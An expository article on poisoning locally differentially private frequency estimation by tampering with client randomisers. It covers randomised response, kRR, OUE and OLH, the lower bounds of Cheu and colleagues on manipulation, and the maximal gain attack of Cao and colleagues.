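# Poisoning Locally Private Learning by Tampering with the Client's Randomiser

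## How local privacy works and where a device can cheat

Local differential privacy (LDP) is a method for collecting statistics about a large group of people without collecting any one person's data. Each person's phone or computer changes its own answer at random, following a fixed recipe, and sends only the changed answer. The company receiving the answers cannot tell which are true, but it knows the recipe, so it can estimate how many people gave each answer. Google used the method to learn about Chrome users' homepages, and Apple has used it to find out which emoji are popular. The method depends on devices following the recipe, but the basic version cannot make them do so.

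The randomiser is the code on the device that randomly changes the raw value, and the report is the message it sends to the server. The raw value and the random draws used to disguise it never leave the device, so the server has only the reports and the randomiser's settings. In the older, central form of differential privacy, a trusted curator keeps everyone's raw data and adds noise once, to the published result, which gives more accurate statistics for the same privacy.

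A company that chooses local privacy therefore accepts less accurate results in exchange for several benefits. In *Manipulation Attacks in Local Differential Privacy*, Cheu, Smith and Ullman (2019) list weak trust assumptions that are easy to explain to novices, simple and efficient protocols, and a lighter legal, ethical and technical burden of data protection for a collector that never holds raw data. The protection is also unusually strong. Wang, Blocki and colleagues (2017) note in *Optimizing Locally Differentially Private Protocols* that it still covers a user when the server is malicious and colludes with every other participant.

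### An honest run with a yes-or-no question

The formal guarantee compares two people with different data. A randomiser A satisfies ε-LDP if, for any two raw values v₁ and v₂ and for every report y that it can send,

Pr[A(v₁) = y] ≤ e^ε × Pr[A(v₂) = y].

Local privacy requires that no report be more than e^ε times as likely under one raw value as under another. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller ε means more noise and more privacy. At ε = 0 the report is independent of the data. At ε = ln 3, about 1.1, the ratio is at most 3, so an observer who starts with even odds on a person's answer can reach odds of at most three to one. At ε = 4 the limit is about 55 to one.

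The oldest randomiser that meets this definition is randomised response, which Stanley Warner proposed in 1965 for survey interviews on embarrassing subjects. The respondent holds a yes-or-no bit and flips it with probability 1/(1 + e^ε) before answering. With ε = ln 3, that probability is one quarter.

Suppose 10,000 people take part and 2,000 of them would truthfully answer yes. About three quarters of those 2,000 report yes, which makes 1,500. Of the 8,000 whose true answer is no, a quarter flip theirs, which makes another 2,000. The server sees about 3,500 yes reports, far too many. But it knows that if nobody at all had a true yes, the flips alone would have produced 2,500, so it subtracts those and keeps the surplus of 1,000. That surplus is still only half of the truth, because each true yes raises the expected count by ¾ − ¼ = ½. So the server multiplies by 2 and arrives at 2,000.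 Bell-Clark, Gascón and colleagues, in *Vεrity*, write the same calculation as a formula, with ρ for the flip probability:

estimated total = (number of yes reports − ρn) / (1 − 2ρ).

The multiplier 1/(1 − 2ρ), called the debiasing factor, is 2 here. It corrects the average but also magnifies the random variation in the reports. The count of yes reports has a standard deviation of about 43, so the final estimate has a standard deviation of about 87, which is tolerable for a true total of 2,000. With ε = 0.1, the flip probability rises to 0.475, the debiasing factor to 20, and the standard deviation of the estimate to about 1,000, half of the true total. Surveying more people reduces the relative error, because the standard deviation grows only with the square root of n. A million respondents at ε = ln 3 would give an estimate of about 200,000 with a standard deviation of under 900. Local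 privacy therefore suits few organisations other than companies with very many users.

### Counting among many items

Most uses involve a choice among more than two values, such as one homepage out of thousands or one emoji out of a few hundred. The number of possible values is called the domain size, d. Three randomisers appear throughout the research on attacks.

The simplest protocol is k-ary randomised response (kRR), in which the device sends one of the d possible items. The true item is somewhat more likely than any other, but when d is large the device usually sends a wrong one. In optimised unary encoding (OUE), the device writes its item as a row of d bits, with a 1 in the item's place and 0s elsewhere, then randomises each bit separately. A 1 stays a 1 with probability one half, and a 0 becomes a 1 with a smaller probability. Optimised local hashing (OLH) uses a shorter message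 than OUE. The device randomly picks a hash function, a rule that sorts the d items into about e^ε + 1 bins. It then applies kRR to its item's bin number and sends the result with the name of the function.

One formula decodes all of these reports, despite their different formats. Wang and colleagues derived it by identifying the items that each report "supports", meaning the items the server should count it towards. A kRR report supports the one item it contains. An OUE report supports every item whose bit is 1, and an OLH report supports every item that its hash function puts in the reported bin. Two probabilities then describe the randomiser: p, the chance that a user's report supports the user's true item, and q, the chance that it supports some other given item.

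| Randomiser | p | q | p and q when e^ε = 3 and d = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| kRR | e^ε / (e^ε + d − 1) | 1 / (e^ε + d − 1) | 0.029 and 0.0098 |
| OUE | 1/2 | 1 / (e^ε + 1) | 0.5 and 0.25 |
| OLH | 1/2 | 1 / (e^ε + 1) | 0.5 and 0.25 |

The shared estimator is

estimated share of item v = (observed share of reports that support v − q) / (p − q).

To see why this works, let f be the true share of users who hold v. Their reports support v with probability p and everyone else's do so with probability q, so the expected share of supporting reports is fp + (1 − f)q = q + f(p − q). Subtracting q and dividing by p − q gives f. If 500 of 10,000 users hold an item, OUE at these settings yields about 250 supporting reports from them and 2,375 from everyone else. The share is then 0.2625, and (0.2625 − 0.25)/0.25 gives 5%. The same formula applies to the survey above, because randomised response is kRR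 with d = 2, and it gives (0.35 − 0.25)/0.5 = 0.2.

The debiasing factor is now 1/(p − q). For OUE and OLH in the table it is 4, and for kRR it is 51, because with a hundred items a kRR report is rarely the true item, so p is close to q. The estimates are also noisier under kRR. By the variance formula that Wang and colleagues derive, with 10,000 people taking part, the estimated count of an item that nobody holds has a standard deviation of about 173 users under OUE and 502 under kRR. For small domains kRR is less noisy than OUE, and *Data Poisoning Attacks to Local Differential Privacy Protocols* (Cao, Jia and Gong, 2019) puts the boundary at d = 3e^ε + 2, which is 11 items here. The choice between OUE and OLH depends on communication and computing, since OUE sends d bits per user, while OLH sends very little but gives the server more computing to do.

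An honest OUE report over 100 items contains about 25 ones, and at most one of them is there because of the item the user holds. The server therefore has to expect reports with many ones unrelated to the user's item.

### Before the randomiser, or in its place

Bell-Clark and colleagues distinguish two ways a dishonest participant can interfere: input tampering and randomiser tampering. Other papers call these input and output poisoning.

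Input tampering means lying about the raw value and then letting the randomiser run as designed. It takes no skill, since a person only has to answer the survey falsely or set a homepage in order to have it counted. The same lie would work on a company that collected raw answers. Cheu and colleagues use input tampering as their baseline. If an attacker controls m of the n users, false inputs can shift the true distribution by about β = m/n, the share of corrupted users, and any collector of voluntary data faces the same risk.

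In randomiser tampering, the attacker discards the randomiser's output and sends a report of their choice. The attacker must control the app, or at least the messages it sends, for example by using a patched copy of the program or a script that imitates its traffic. The effect is larger because the server's debiasing amplifies the false report along with the honest signal.

Researchers make different assumptions about how hard it is to gain control of the randomiser. Bell-Clark and colleagues treat proprietary code in a mobile app as a real obstacle, because an ordinary user can only lie about the input until somebody hacks the app. Cao and colleagues assume no obstacle. They reason that the randomiser runs on the user's side, so the attacker can read it and learn the domain size, the format of the reports and which reports support which items. The second assumption seems safer for a defender.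 A phone's owner can inspect the app for as long as they like, and Chrome's collection code was in the public repository of Chromium, the open-source project behind the browser.

An attacker also needs to control many participants, either by taking over other people's devices with malicious software or by using fake accounts, which are cheap. Cao and colleagues cite an earlier measurement study in which a Hotmail account cost between $0.004 and $0.03 on the underground market and a phone-verified Google account cost between $0.03 and $0.50. At the Google prices, 50,000 accounts, enough to make up 5% of a survey with a million participants, would have cost $1,500 to $25,000. Prices will have changed since, and some systems do not count participants by account. Operating-system telemetry, for example, comes from installed machines, so an attacker would have to imitate those instead.

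The two sources have slightly different effects. A hijacked device replaces an honest report with a false one, while a fake account adds a false report to the honest ones.

### Why the server cannot check

The obvious remedy would be for the server to look at the randomiser's work. It cannot do so directly without destroying the privacy it promised. Take randomised response again: a server that sees the report "yes" and also learns that the device flipped its answer knows that the true answer is "no". The random draws are as secret as the data. (A device can prove cryptographically that it added its noise honestly while revealing neither, but none of the plain protocols above includes such a proof.)

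The report itself also cannot reveal cheating. If a report y has a positive probability under the raw value v₁, the definition's inequality, which must also hold with the two values swapped, requires any other value v₂ to produce y with at least e^−ε times that probability. This is also positive, so every value can produce the same set of reports. Statisticians and privacy researchers value this as plausible deniability, since no report can prove that its sender has a particular answer. The same property protects an attacker, because the honest randomiser could have produced any well-formed report from the attacker's real data.

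With kRR over 100 items and e^ε = 3, an honest user who does not hold item 7 reports it with probability 1/102. Among 10,000 such users, about 98 will report it, so a server cannot tell from one more report of item 7 whether its sender cheated.

The server can reject a malformed message, such as an item outside the domain or a row with the wrong number of bits. It can also reject a well-formed message that an honest device is very unlikely to send. For example, an honest device would send an OUE report of all ones over 100 items with a probability of roughly 10⁻⁶⁰. If an attacker keeps the number of ones near 25, each report looks ordinary, and the server can detect the attack only from patterns across many reports, such as too many of them agreeing on the same few items.

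### Where companies have used it

In *Learning Statistics with Privacy, aided by the Flip of a Coin* (2014), Google announced RAPPOR, a system for Chrome built on randomised response. Wang and colleagues say it was meant partly to find out about unwanted or malicious hijacking of users' settings, such as a changed homepage or search engine. That is an awkward use for a method that trusts the device, because the software that hijacks a homepage runs on the same machine as the randomiser. According to Mironov's *Differential Privacy in the Industry*, RAPPOR ran from 2014 to 2019 and covered more than 200 metrics, and its main problems were accuracy and the loss of privacy over time. Kochi's 2018 Chromium change, *Remove RAPPOR stat collecting code*, deleted the collection for two web features because the developers had moved to another system, UKM.

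Google also used local noise in Gboard, its Android keyboard, to discover words missing from the dictionary. The technical report *Private federated discovery of out-of-vocabulary words for Gboard* (2024) describes the system. Ted's *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy* lists its local budget as ε = 10, which is a loose guarantee when the local noise is the only protection. In March 2025, *Discovering new words with confidential federated analytics* (Van Overveldt and Ramage, 2025) announced a different technique, which replaced the local one in Gboard, according to InfoQ (2025).

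Bell-Clark and colleagues describe how Google's Privacy Sandbox also used randomised response, to disguise whether an online advertisement had led to a purchase. That programme is closing too. *Update on Plans for Privacy Sandbox Technologies* lists the Attribution Reporting API, the browser feature for measuring such purchases, among the technologies Google had decided to retire. Lin (2025), in *Intent to Deprecate and Remove*, put the API's use at about 20% of page loads and planned to remove it in Chrome version 150. The reviewers approved only the deprecation and wanted to see lower usage before agreeing to the removal.

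Apple's *Differential Privacy Overview*, from the time of iOS 11, lists new words, emoji, troublesome websites in Safari and types of health data among the things the company counted with local noise, at privacy budgets of 2 or 4 per contribution. Apple limited contributions to one or two a day and attached no identifier to them. Leaving out the identifier is good for privacy, but it means that the daily limit presumably also depends on the device, unless contributions are counted with some anonymous token.

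Apple now uses the approach for Genmoji, its custom emoji generator. Its servers ask randomly chosen devices whether they have seen a particular fragment of a prompt, and the devices answer with a noisy signal, which Apple has tuned so that a term stays hidden until hundreds of people use it. Apple has extended the idea to email, where devices that have opted in compare a few recent messages with synthetic ones and send a noisy signal indicating the closest match. The most popular synthetic messages can then become training or test data for Apple's text features. Apple planned to bring the Genmoji method to several more tools, and *Device Analytics & Privacy* (2025) still lists differential privacy among the protections for iPhone analytics.

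Microsoft's use of local privacy is harder to date. *Collecting Telemetry Data Privately* presents local mechanisms for repeated counts, such as daily app use, which Microsoft deployed across millions of Windows devices. Microsoft (2020) wrote that differential privacy was helping it collect Windows usage data remotely. FPF's brief *PETs Use Case Measuring Digital Literacy with Telemetry Data Using Differential Privacy* (2026) describes Microsoft applying differential privacy to signals from American consumers' Windows machines. The brief shows continued use of differential privacy on telemetry, but it does not establish whether the local mechanisms are still running, because differential privacy does not require noise to be added on the device.

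Research on attacks takes its examples from systems like these. Cao and colleagues imagine an attacker who makes a phishing page look like a popular Chrome homepage, inflates the popularity of a malicious app, or pushes chosen emoji into the recommendations. These scenarios are hypothetical, and the experiments used one synthetic dataset and two real ones without involving Chrome, Windows or iOS. A real attack of this kind would be hard to recognise even afterwards, because in the company's statistics it would look like a homepage or an emoji that had become more popular.

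## A yes-or-no question: why one false report counts many times

The server's debiasing enlarges false reports along with honest ones. Cheu and colleagues used this observation to develop a theory of how much damage a given number of corrupted users can do, and how much of that damage no design can prevent. They credit Ambainis, Jakobsson and Lipmaa (2004) and Moran and Naor (2006) with noticing that randomised response can be manipulated. They then showed that every non-interactive local protocol, in which each device sends its report without waiting for the others, has the same weakness.

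### The size of the shift

It is convenient to write "no" as −1 and "yes" as +1. The result of the survey is then a mean between −1 and +1, and a mean of 0 stands for an even split. Randomised response flips a value x with probability 1/(e^ε + 1), so the average report is

x × (e^ε − 1)/(e^ε + 1).

To recover x on average, the server multiplies by the inverse,

c = (e^ε + 1)/(e^ε − 1).

This is the previous section's debiasing factor, written in terms of ε. It equals 2 at ε = ln 3, as before, and is close to 2/ε for small ε.

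Suppose an attacker controls m of the n devices and makes each of them send +1. The server multiplies each report by c, so each one counts as c. If the attacker picked the devices at random from an evenly divided population, their honest reports would have averaged 0, so the estimate moves by (m/n) × c. Under input tampering, the same devices pretend to hold +1 but run the randomiser properly. Their reports then average 1/c, which becomes 1 after the server multiplies by c, so the estimate moves by only m/n.

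The table shows this for a million participants, 10,000 of them corrupted, and a true mean of 0. The sampling error is the standard deviation of the estimate when everyone is honest. It equals c/√n, because the estimate is then an average of n numbers that are each +c or −c with equal probability.

| ε | Debiasing factor | Honest sampling error | Shift from input tampering | Shift from randomiser tampering |
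|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 20.0 | 0.020 | 0.01 | 0.200 |
| 1 | 2.16 | 0.0022 | 0.01 | 0.022 |
| 2 | 1.31 | 0.0013 | 0.01 | 0.013 |
| 4 | 1.04 | 0.0010 | 0.01 | 0.010 |

A mean of 0.2 corresponds to 60% answering yes, so at ε = 0.1 one participant in a hundred can make an even split look like a 60–40 majority. If the same people only lied about their answers, they would move the estimate by half a standard deviation, which the noise would hide. At ε = 4 an attacker gains almost nothing by replacing the randomiser, but the noise also gives little privacy. Apple's published privacy budgets of 2 and 4 would put a yes-or-no question in this safer part of the table, although Apple mostly counts items from long lists, where poisoning is more effective.

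Dividing the shift by the sampling error gives m/√n, which does not depend on ε. The forced reports shift the estimate by ten standard deviations in every row. In a survey of a million devices, corrupting a thousand (0.1%) would shift the estimate by as much as the sampling error at any privacy level. Large surveys are more exposed in one sense, because the share of devices an attacker needs to outweigh the noise shrinks as the survey grows.

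An attacker who sees what each device is about to send, and overrides only reports of −1, can do about twice as well. Each change then counts for 2c, and the shift in the example becomes 0.043 at ε = 1 and 0.4 at ε = 0.1. Cheu and colleagues prove that no attack on randomised response can do better, because corrupted devices cannot move the estimate by more than 2c × m/n. With the honest noise included, their bound keeps the total error below 0.05 at ε = 1 and below 0.47 at ε = 0.1 with 99% probability, though 0.47 is a large error on a scale from −1 to +1.

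### Why a cleverer server does not help

Neither a newer randomiser nor a server that uses a smarter method than averaging can do better. The proof has two steps.

The first concerns the randomiser. Cheu and colleagues use a lemma by Kairouz, Oh and Viswanath: any ε-LDP randomiser for a single bit can be simulated by running randomised response and then processing its output without looking at the data again. The construction is short. Let a be the probability that the randomiser R sends some report y when the bit is +1, and b the probability when the bit is −1. After randomised response has produced +1, send y with probability

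(e^ε a − b)/(e^ε − 1),

and after it has produced −1, send y with the same expression but with a and b exchanged. Averaging over the flips of randomised response gives back exactly a and b. The expressions are valid probabilities because they add up to 1 over all reports and are never negative, and they are never negative because the LDP condition requires b ≤ e^ε a and a ≤ e^ε b. Every private randomiser for one bit is therefore randomised response with some extra processing on top. An attacker who can beat randomised response can beat all of them, by fixing the hidden bit at +1 and running the extra processing as designed.

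In the example at ε = 1, a server looking at the reports could do barely better than chance at telling the tampered survey from one in which nobody cheats but the true mean is 0.022. In the tampered survey, the population is evenly divided, 990,000 honest devices send +1 or −1 with equal probability, and 10,000 corrupted devices send +1. The number of +1 reports is about 505,000, with a standard deviation of 497. In the honest survey, each report is +1 with probability 0.505, so the count is again about 505,000, with a standard deviation of 500. The order of the reports doesn't help the server either, because the attacker chose the corrupted devices at random.

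Any estimate the server makes will be almost the same in both cases, but the true value is 0 in one and 0.022 in the other. The estimate must therefore be wrong by at least 0.011 in one of them. At ε = 0.1, the true values are 0 and 0.2, so the error must be at least 0.1 in one case.

This is slightly too favourable to the server, because it assumes the attacker only pushes upwards. If the attacker might push either way, a population with a true mean of −0.022 and 10,000 forced reports of +1 looks the same to the server as one with a true mean of +0.022 and 10,000 forced reports of −1, since both yield about 500,000 reports of each kind. The server's best answer is 0, which is wrong by 0.022 in either case. Plain averaging has the same error in the table, so for a yes-or-no question the simple server was already about as good as any server can be.

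The formal theorem is weaker. Cheu and colleagues show that, with at least 931 users and at most an eighth of them corrupted, any ε-LDP protocol errs by at least c × (m/2n + √(ln 6/2n)) with probability at least 1/78, either under their attack or with no attack. In the example, this error is 0.013 at ε = 1 and 0.12 at ε = 0.1. The probability is as low as 1/78 because the proof has to cover every n and m and rounds generously to do so. The direct comparison above gives about one half. They also show that the attack works under approximate differential privacy, a weaker guarantee that allows the privacy condition to fail with a small probability δ.

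With raw data, a share β of bad entries causes an unavoidable error of about β, and local noise multiplies this error by c. Cheu and colleagues read their attacks as showing that no robust estimator applied to the reports can remove this factor. Robust estimators are a natural remedy because they tolerate a certain share of bad data. For example, one absurd entry barely changes a median income. Robust methods work by ignoring or shrinking values that lie far from the rest, but in randomised response every report is either +1 or −1, so there are no outliers to trim.

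The theorem covers only what a server can infer from the reports. It does not rule out other defences, such as looking for signs that one machine is running a thousand accounts or requiring devices to prove that they ran the right program.

### From two answers to many

With d possible answers the attacker has more room. Consider a server that estimates the popularity of d items and measures its total error as the sum, over all items, of the gap between the estimated and the true share. Cheu and colleagues show that randomiser tampering can move the estimate by about

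m√d/(εn),

which is larger than the m/n of input tampering by a factor of √d/ε.

The attacker reduces the long list to a yes-or-no question by splitting the d items at random into two halves and asking whether a user's item is in the first half, H. Each item has some probability of producing a given report, and these probabilities are within a factor of e^ε of each other. Because the split is random, the higher and lower probabilities mostly cancel within each half, so the average over H differs from the average over the other half by a proportion of only about ε/√d.

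In effect, the device answers the question about H under a privacy budget of about ε/√d instead of ε, so the debiasing factor is on the order of √d/ε. A corrupted device exploits this factor by running the simulation described above with the hidden bit fixed at "yes, in H", which produces a report that exaggerates the faint difference between the two halves. This goes further than ordinary input tampering, in which the device would only pretend to hold an item from H. Under this attack, reports from a completely flat distribution look to the server like honest reports from one in which half of the items are more popular than the other half.

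Ignoring constants, the error with d = 100, ε = 1 and n = 1,000,000 honest users is about d/(ε√n) = 0.1. If 1% of the users tamper with their randomisers, they add about 0.1 more, compared with 0.01 if they only lie about their data. In general, the added error from tampering matches the honest error once the number of corrupted users, m, reaches about √(nd).

Cheu and colleagues express the same result as a breakdown point, the largest share of corrupted users that any protocol can tolerate while still guaranteeing a useful answer. For estimating frequencies over d items, it is near ε/√d. At ε = 1, that is roughly 10% of users for 100 items and 1% for 10,000. At ε = 0.1 and 10,000 items, about one corrupted user in a thousand is enough to make the estimate meaningless.

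The paper's summary table covers five tasks. It appears here with β for the share m/n and without some logarithmic factors. In every row, input tampering causes an error of about β.

| Task and measure of error | Best honest error | Added by corrupted users, even with the best protocol | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Popularity of d items, total error | d/(ε√n) | β√d/ε | ε/√d |
| Testing whether d items are equally popular | √d/(ε√n) | β√d/ε | ε/√d |
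| Popularity of d items, worst single item | √(log d)/(ε√n) | β/ε | ε |
| d separate yes-or-no questions, worst question | √(d log d)/(ε√n) | β/ε | ε |
| Average of gradients, straight-line distance | √d/(ε√n) | β/ε | ε |

The number of items matters in the first two rows because the attacker can spread small errors over all d items and the measure adds them up. When only the worst single item counts, more items help the attacker little. In the problem of finding which items are popular, the attacker can do more damage by a further factor of log d, even against the best protocol in the paper. This is because the protocol divides the users into about log₂ d groups, each reporting one binary digit of the item's name, and a smaller group is easier to sway.

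The row on gradients applies to training machine-learning models. A gradient is a list of d numbers, one for each adjustable parameter of the model, that gives the direction in which to change the parameters to fit one user's data better. Each training step averages many users' gradients, here scaled to a length of at most 1, and moves the model accordingly. Corrupted users can shift that average by about β/ε regardless of the model's size, while the noise from honest users grows with √d, so the noise is often larger than the attack in any one step. The attack can still add up over many steps, because an attacker can push in the same direction every time, while the noise points in a new random direction at each step.

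### Equal accuracy, unequal robustness

The limits in the table hold for the best protocol for each task. An engineer choosing among protocols would normally compare only their accuracy with honest users, but Cheu and colleagues describe two protocols that are identical by that measure and perform very differently under attack.

In the robust protocol, each user i receives a public random row sᵢ of d signs, +1 or −1, one for each item. The attacker can see the row, but the user does not choose it. The device takes the sign for the user's item, applies randomised response to it and sends the resulting bit. The server multiplies each user's row by that user's bit and by c, then averages the results over all users. This works because the sign for the user's own item always agrees with itself, so it adds up over many users, while the signs for other items agree with it only half the time and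 cancel out.

The fragile version differs only in that the device draws the row of signs itself and sends the whole row, multiplied by its noisy bit. With honest users, the server's output has exactly the same distribution as before, but a corrupted device can now send any row.

Suppose an attacker wants to push the estimates for 100 items in a chosen pattern, some up and others down, at ε = 1. With a public row, a corrupted device can only choose whether to send the row as it is or with all its signs reversed. A random row agrees with any given pattern in about half of its places, so with the better of the two options, agreeing places outnumber disagreeing ones by only about 8 out of 100. If the device can make its own row, it can match the pattern in all 100 places. When 1% of the users are corrupted, the estimates move in the chosen pattern by a total of about 0.17 in the robust protocol,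 roughly the size of the honest error, and by about 2.2 in the fragile one. Two popularity lists can differ by a total of at most 2, so the fragile protocol's output is then worthless.

The surplus generally grows like √d and the full row like d, so the damage is of order m√d/(εn) in the first case and md/(εn) in the second. The second figure also applies to the simplest extension of randomised response to many items, where a device sends one noisy bit per item. The device has similar freedom with the OUE reports of the previous section, since it fills in every bit.

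The one-bit protocol's public string protects the estimates as a whole but not any particular one, so the protocol loses its advantage against an attacker who cares about only one item. A corrupted device can always send +1 for that item by reversing the row's signs when necessary, so each false report adds c/n to the item's estimated share in both versions.

One-bit reports do well on the other tasks for the same reason. To average gradients, the server gives each user a random direction in d-dimensional space, and the device uses randomised response to report whether its gradient points more towards that direction or away from it. Because each report contains so little information, the server scales it up by about c√d. But a random direction in a high-dimensional space is almost at right angles to whatever direction the attacker prefers, so only about 1/√d of the report's length counts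 towards the attacker's direction. The √d and 1/√d cancel, which leaves the β/ε in the table.

These protocols are safe only if the attacker cannot exploit the randomness, as the row on d yes-or-no questions shows. Its protocol uses the public string to divide the users into d groups and asks each group one question. With 100 questions and a million users, each group has 10,000 members. An attacker who corrupts 10,000 devices before the groups are drawn will have about 100 in each and can do little. An attacker who sees the assignment first can corrupt an entire group and dictate the answer to its question. Cheu and colleagues prove their bound for this protocol only against attackers who choose their devices without knowing the string. This condition looks difficult to enforce when accounts can be faked, since an attacker might keep registering new ones until enough of them land in the right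 group.

### What later theory adds

The lower bound for d items in the 2019 analysis is smaller than the damage the best protocol allows by a factor of about √(log n). Acharya, Sun and Zhang (2021), in *Robust Testing and Estimation under Manipulation Attacks*, remove the logarithm from the lower bound by assuming a stronger attacker, who reads every intended report before choosing which to replace. They ask how many reports someone would have to change, on average, to make one population's output look like another's. If that number is at most half of what the attacker can change, no server can reliably tell the two populations apart.

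Their work also shows that compressing reports amplifies attacks even without noise. If each device adds no noise but can send only ℓ bits, too few to name one of d items, an attacker gains a factor of about √(d/2^ℓ) over the raw-data baseline. Under strong local privacy (ε ≤ 1), compression adds no further amplification, because the factor of √d/ε is already larger. This helps explain how a single bit can be the robust choice there. The case for one bit is weaker when the privacy budget is loose, and *Robust Estimation of Sparse Numerical Vectors under Local Differential Privacy* (Zhao, Yue and colleagues, 2026) cites an extension that adjusts the complexity of the public string to the budget.

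The server's method matters more than the fragile example suggests. *Robust Estimation of Discrete Distributions under Local Differential Privacy* (Chhor and Sentenac, 2022) studies data that arrive in batches, such as values from n hospitals with k patients each. Each patient's value has noise added, and a share β of the hospitals are dishonest. The devices use no public string and send a full row of noisy bits, much like RAPPOR. The server measures whether the batches vary together more than honest noise would explain, instead of averaging everything. It gives high scores to the batches most responsible for the excess and deletes batches at random in proportion to their scores until the excess is gone. The remaining error from dishonest sources is about β√d/(ε√k), apart from a logarithmic factor. With k = 1, the factor multiplying β is √d/ε, the same as Cheu and colleagues obtained with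 public strings.

A good filter can make up for a permissive report format, at least in theory. It cannot beat the lower bound, which Chhor and Sentenac prove again for their setting. Their algorithm also needs an estimate of the dishonest share and a number of sources that grows with d. By their reading, a batch of k privatised values is only about as informative as kε²/d raw ones. A hospital that sends 1,000 noisy values over 100 categories at ε = 1 therefore contributes about as much as ten raw records, both to accuracy and to the server's ability to spot a dishonest hospital.

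Li, Berrett and Yu (2022), in *On robustness and local differential privacy*, analyse input tampering, where bad data enter before the randomiser runs. In the estimation problems they study, handling privacy and contamination together is as hard as the harder of the two alone, and a stricter privacy budget does not increase the error that the bad data cause. Some standard private procedures are robust without modification. Chhor and Sentenac contrast this with their own setting, where the contamination comes after the noise and the usual procedure fails. The amplification therefore comes from control of the randomiser, and forcing devices to run it honestly would be enough to remove the factor of √d/ε.

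Zhao and colleagues consider users who each hold several items, such as a list of installed apps. The one-bit protocol extends naturally to this case by adding up the public signs at all of a user's s items, which gives a number between −s and s. A wide range of permitted values helps an attacker, because a corrupted device can send the largest one without looking odd. They therefore cut the number off at about √s in either direction and correct exactly for the resulting bias. With 25 items the cut-off is 5, and their formula gives a correction factor of about 1.44, so the most that one report can contribute falls from 25 units to about 7 before privacy noise is added. For any attack, the added error from m corrupted users is at most of the order of m√(ds)/(εn) when the attacker cannot choose which users to corrupt, and the bound is slightly higher when the attacker can. Laplace noise, the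 most common noise in differential privacy, is unsuitable for the same reason. It has no maximum, so the server cannot reject any report as impossible.

All of these bounds on randomiser tampering are for non-interactive protocols. In an interactive protocol, the server can choose its question to one user based on earlier users' reports. For a single yes-or-no question, this does not seem to help the server as long as each person answers once. The simulation by randomised response works for whatever randomiser the server picks next, so a corrupted device can still fix the hidden bit at +1 and process it as instructed. The proof does not extend as easily to many items, because it relies on a random split of the items that the randomisers were not built to detect. An interactive server could use early reports to find the suspicious split and aim later questions at it. The proof leaves open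 whether that would reduce the damage.

There is little evidence on interactive protocols. Li and colleagues' definition allows interaction, and one of their examples estimates a median by asking users in turn and adjusting a running guess after each noisy answer. Their proof of its robustness covers only input tampering. *Data Poisoning Attacks to Locally Differentially Private Triangle Counting Protocols* (2026) tests false reports on protocols that count triangles (groups of three people who are all connected) in a social network. The attack still works on the interactive protocols but gains less than on the non-interactive ones, because honest users' information about their own connections dilutes the poisoned data. The experiments cover only particular attacks on one kind of statistic, so an attack designed around the interaction might do better.

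## Counting popular items: pushing a chosen item up

Someone who wants a phishing page to appear among the popular homepages cares about only one entry in the list. The bounds of Cheu and colleagues mostly concern damage to the whole list, so they describe this aim poorly. Cao and colleagues worked out the best attack for it against kRR, OUE and OLH. Their attacker chooses r target items to promote and adds fake accounts to the honest users until a share β of all reports is false. The attacker's gain is the total rise in the targets' estimated shares over what the server would have estimated from the honest users alone.

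### What one false report is worth

Take a single target that a share f of the honest users hold, and let s be the fraction of fake reports that support it. An honest report supports the target with probability q + f(p − q), so the expected share of supporting reports is

(1 − β) × (q + f(p − q)) + βs.

The server subtracts q and divides by p − q, as it does for every item. The result is f plus a surplus:

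gain = β × [(s − q)/(p − q) − f].

The fraction (s − q)/(p − q) is the average number of holders the server counts per fake account. The small −f term appears because the extra accounts dilute the honest holders. If the fake accounts behave like real holders, s equals p and the fraction is 1. If every fake report supports the target, s is 1 and the fraction exceeds 1, so the server counts more than one holder per fake account.

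The attacker controls only β and s in this formula. With several targets the gains add up, and the total depends only on how many targets the average fake report supports. The attacker can therefore choose the best report for each account separately, without any information about the honest users' data.

Cao and colleagues compare three ways of filling in the fake reports. The simplest is to send a random valid message, which achieves almost nothing under kRR and OLH. It works under OUE because a random row has a 1 in any given place half of the time, as often as the row of an honest user who holds that item. The server therefore counts each fake account as a holder of every item, and each target gains about β. However, random rows are easy to spot. Over 1,024 items at ε = 1, they contain about 512 ones, while an honest row contains about 276, give or take 14.

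The next strategy is input tampering, in which malicious clients replace their true item with a target before running the randomiser. This gives a total gain of β(1 − f_T) under every protocol, where f_T is the targets' combined true share.

In the maximal gain attack, each account sends a report that supports as many targets as possible. No other set of reports from the same accounts achieves a larger expected gain.

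### The best report for each protocol

A kRR report names one item, so the best report names any one of the targets. The fake accounts divide their support among the r targets, and the total gain is β × [(1 − rq)/(p − q) − f_T]. With kRR's values of p and q, this becomes

β(1 − f_T) + β(d − r)/(e^ε − 1).

The attacker's gain grows with the number of items d. With 1,024 items at ε = 1, an honest user sends their true item in only about one in 377 reports. The server compensates by counting each report of an item as about 597 people, and it counts false reports the same way.

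In an OUE report the attacker can set the bits of all r targets to 1, and the targets do not compete with each other. Each contributes (1 − q)/(p − q), which equals 2e^ε/(e^ε − 1), so the total gain is

β(2r − f_T) + 2βr/(e^ε − 1).

To keep the row from looking too empty, Cao and colleagues' attacker sets random non-target bits to 1 until the row has as many ones as an honest row has on average. With one target among 1,024 items at ε = 1, that means 274 extra ones. They don't reduce the attacker's gain, which counts only the target bits. They also leave the other items' estimates almost unchanged, since each of those items receives a 1 about as often as the server expects from people who don't hold it. An attacker would do better to vary the number of ones from row to row, as it varies in honest data, because tens of thousands of rows with exactly 275 ones would be easy to notice.

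OLH has the same p and q as OUE, so in theory it gives the attacker the same gain. With one target, the device only has to pick any hash function, work out which bin the target falls into and send that bin number without noise. With several targets, it has to find a hash function that puts all of them into the same bin.

Cao and colleagues' attacker tries random hash functions to find one that puts as many targets as possible into the same bin. At ε = 1 their version of OLH has four bins, so a random function puts five given targets into one bin with a probability of 1 in 256. They found that a few hundred tries per account were enough to approach the theoretical gain for five targets. For ten targets the probability is 1 in 262,144, and their attacker stopped after 1,000 tries and kept the best function found. In an experiment with ten targets and 5% fake users, this gave a total gain of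 1.18, while the formula gives 1.58, which implies that the average fake report supported about eight of the ten targets. The researchers chose the limit of 1,000, but an ordinary computer could try 262,144 functions on ten items in well under a second.

The search works only because the device picks its own hash function. A server could remove this freedom by assigning the function, much as the public signs do in Cheu and colleagues' robust protocol. Cao and colleagues warn that an untrusted server might assign a function that gives every item its own bin, so that the bin number would reveal the item. This objection seems too strong, because the device still randomises the bin number before sending it, and that step alone satisfies ε-LDP for any hash function. However, assigning the function would not stop an attacker with a single target, who can always report the bin that target falls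 into.

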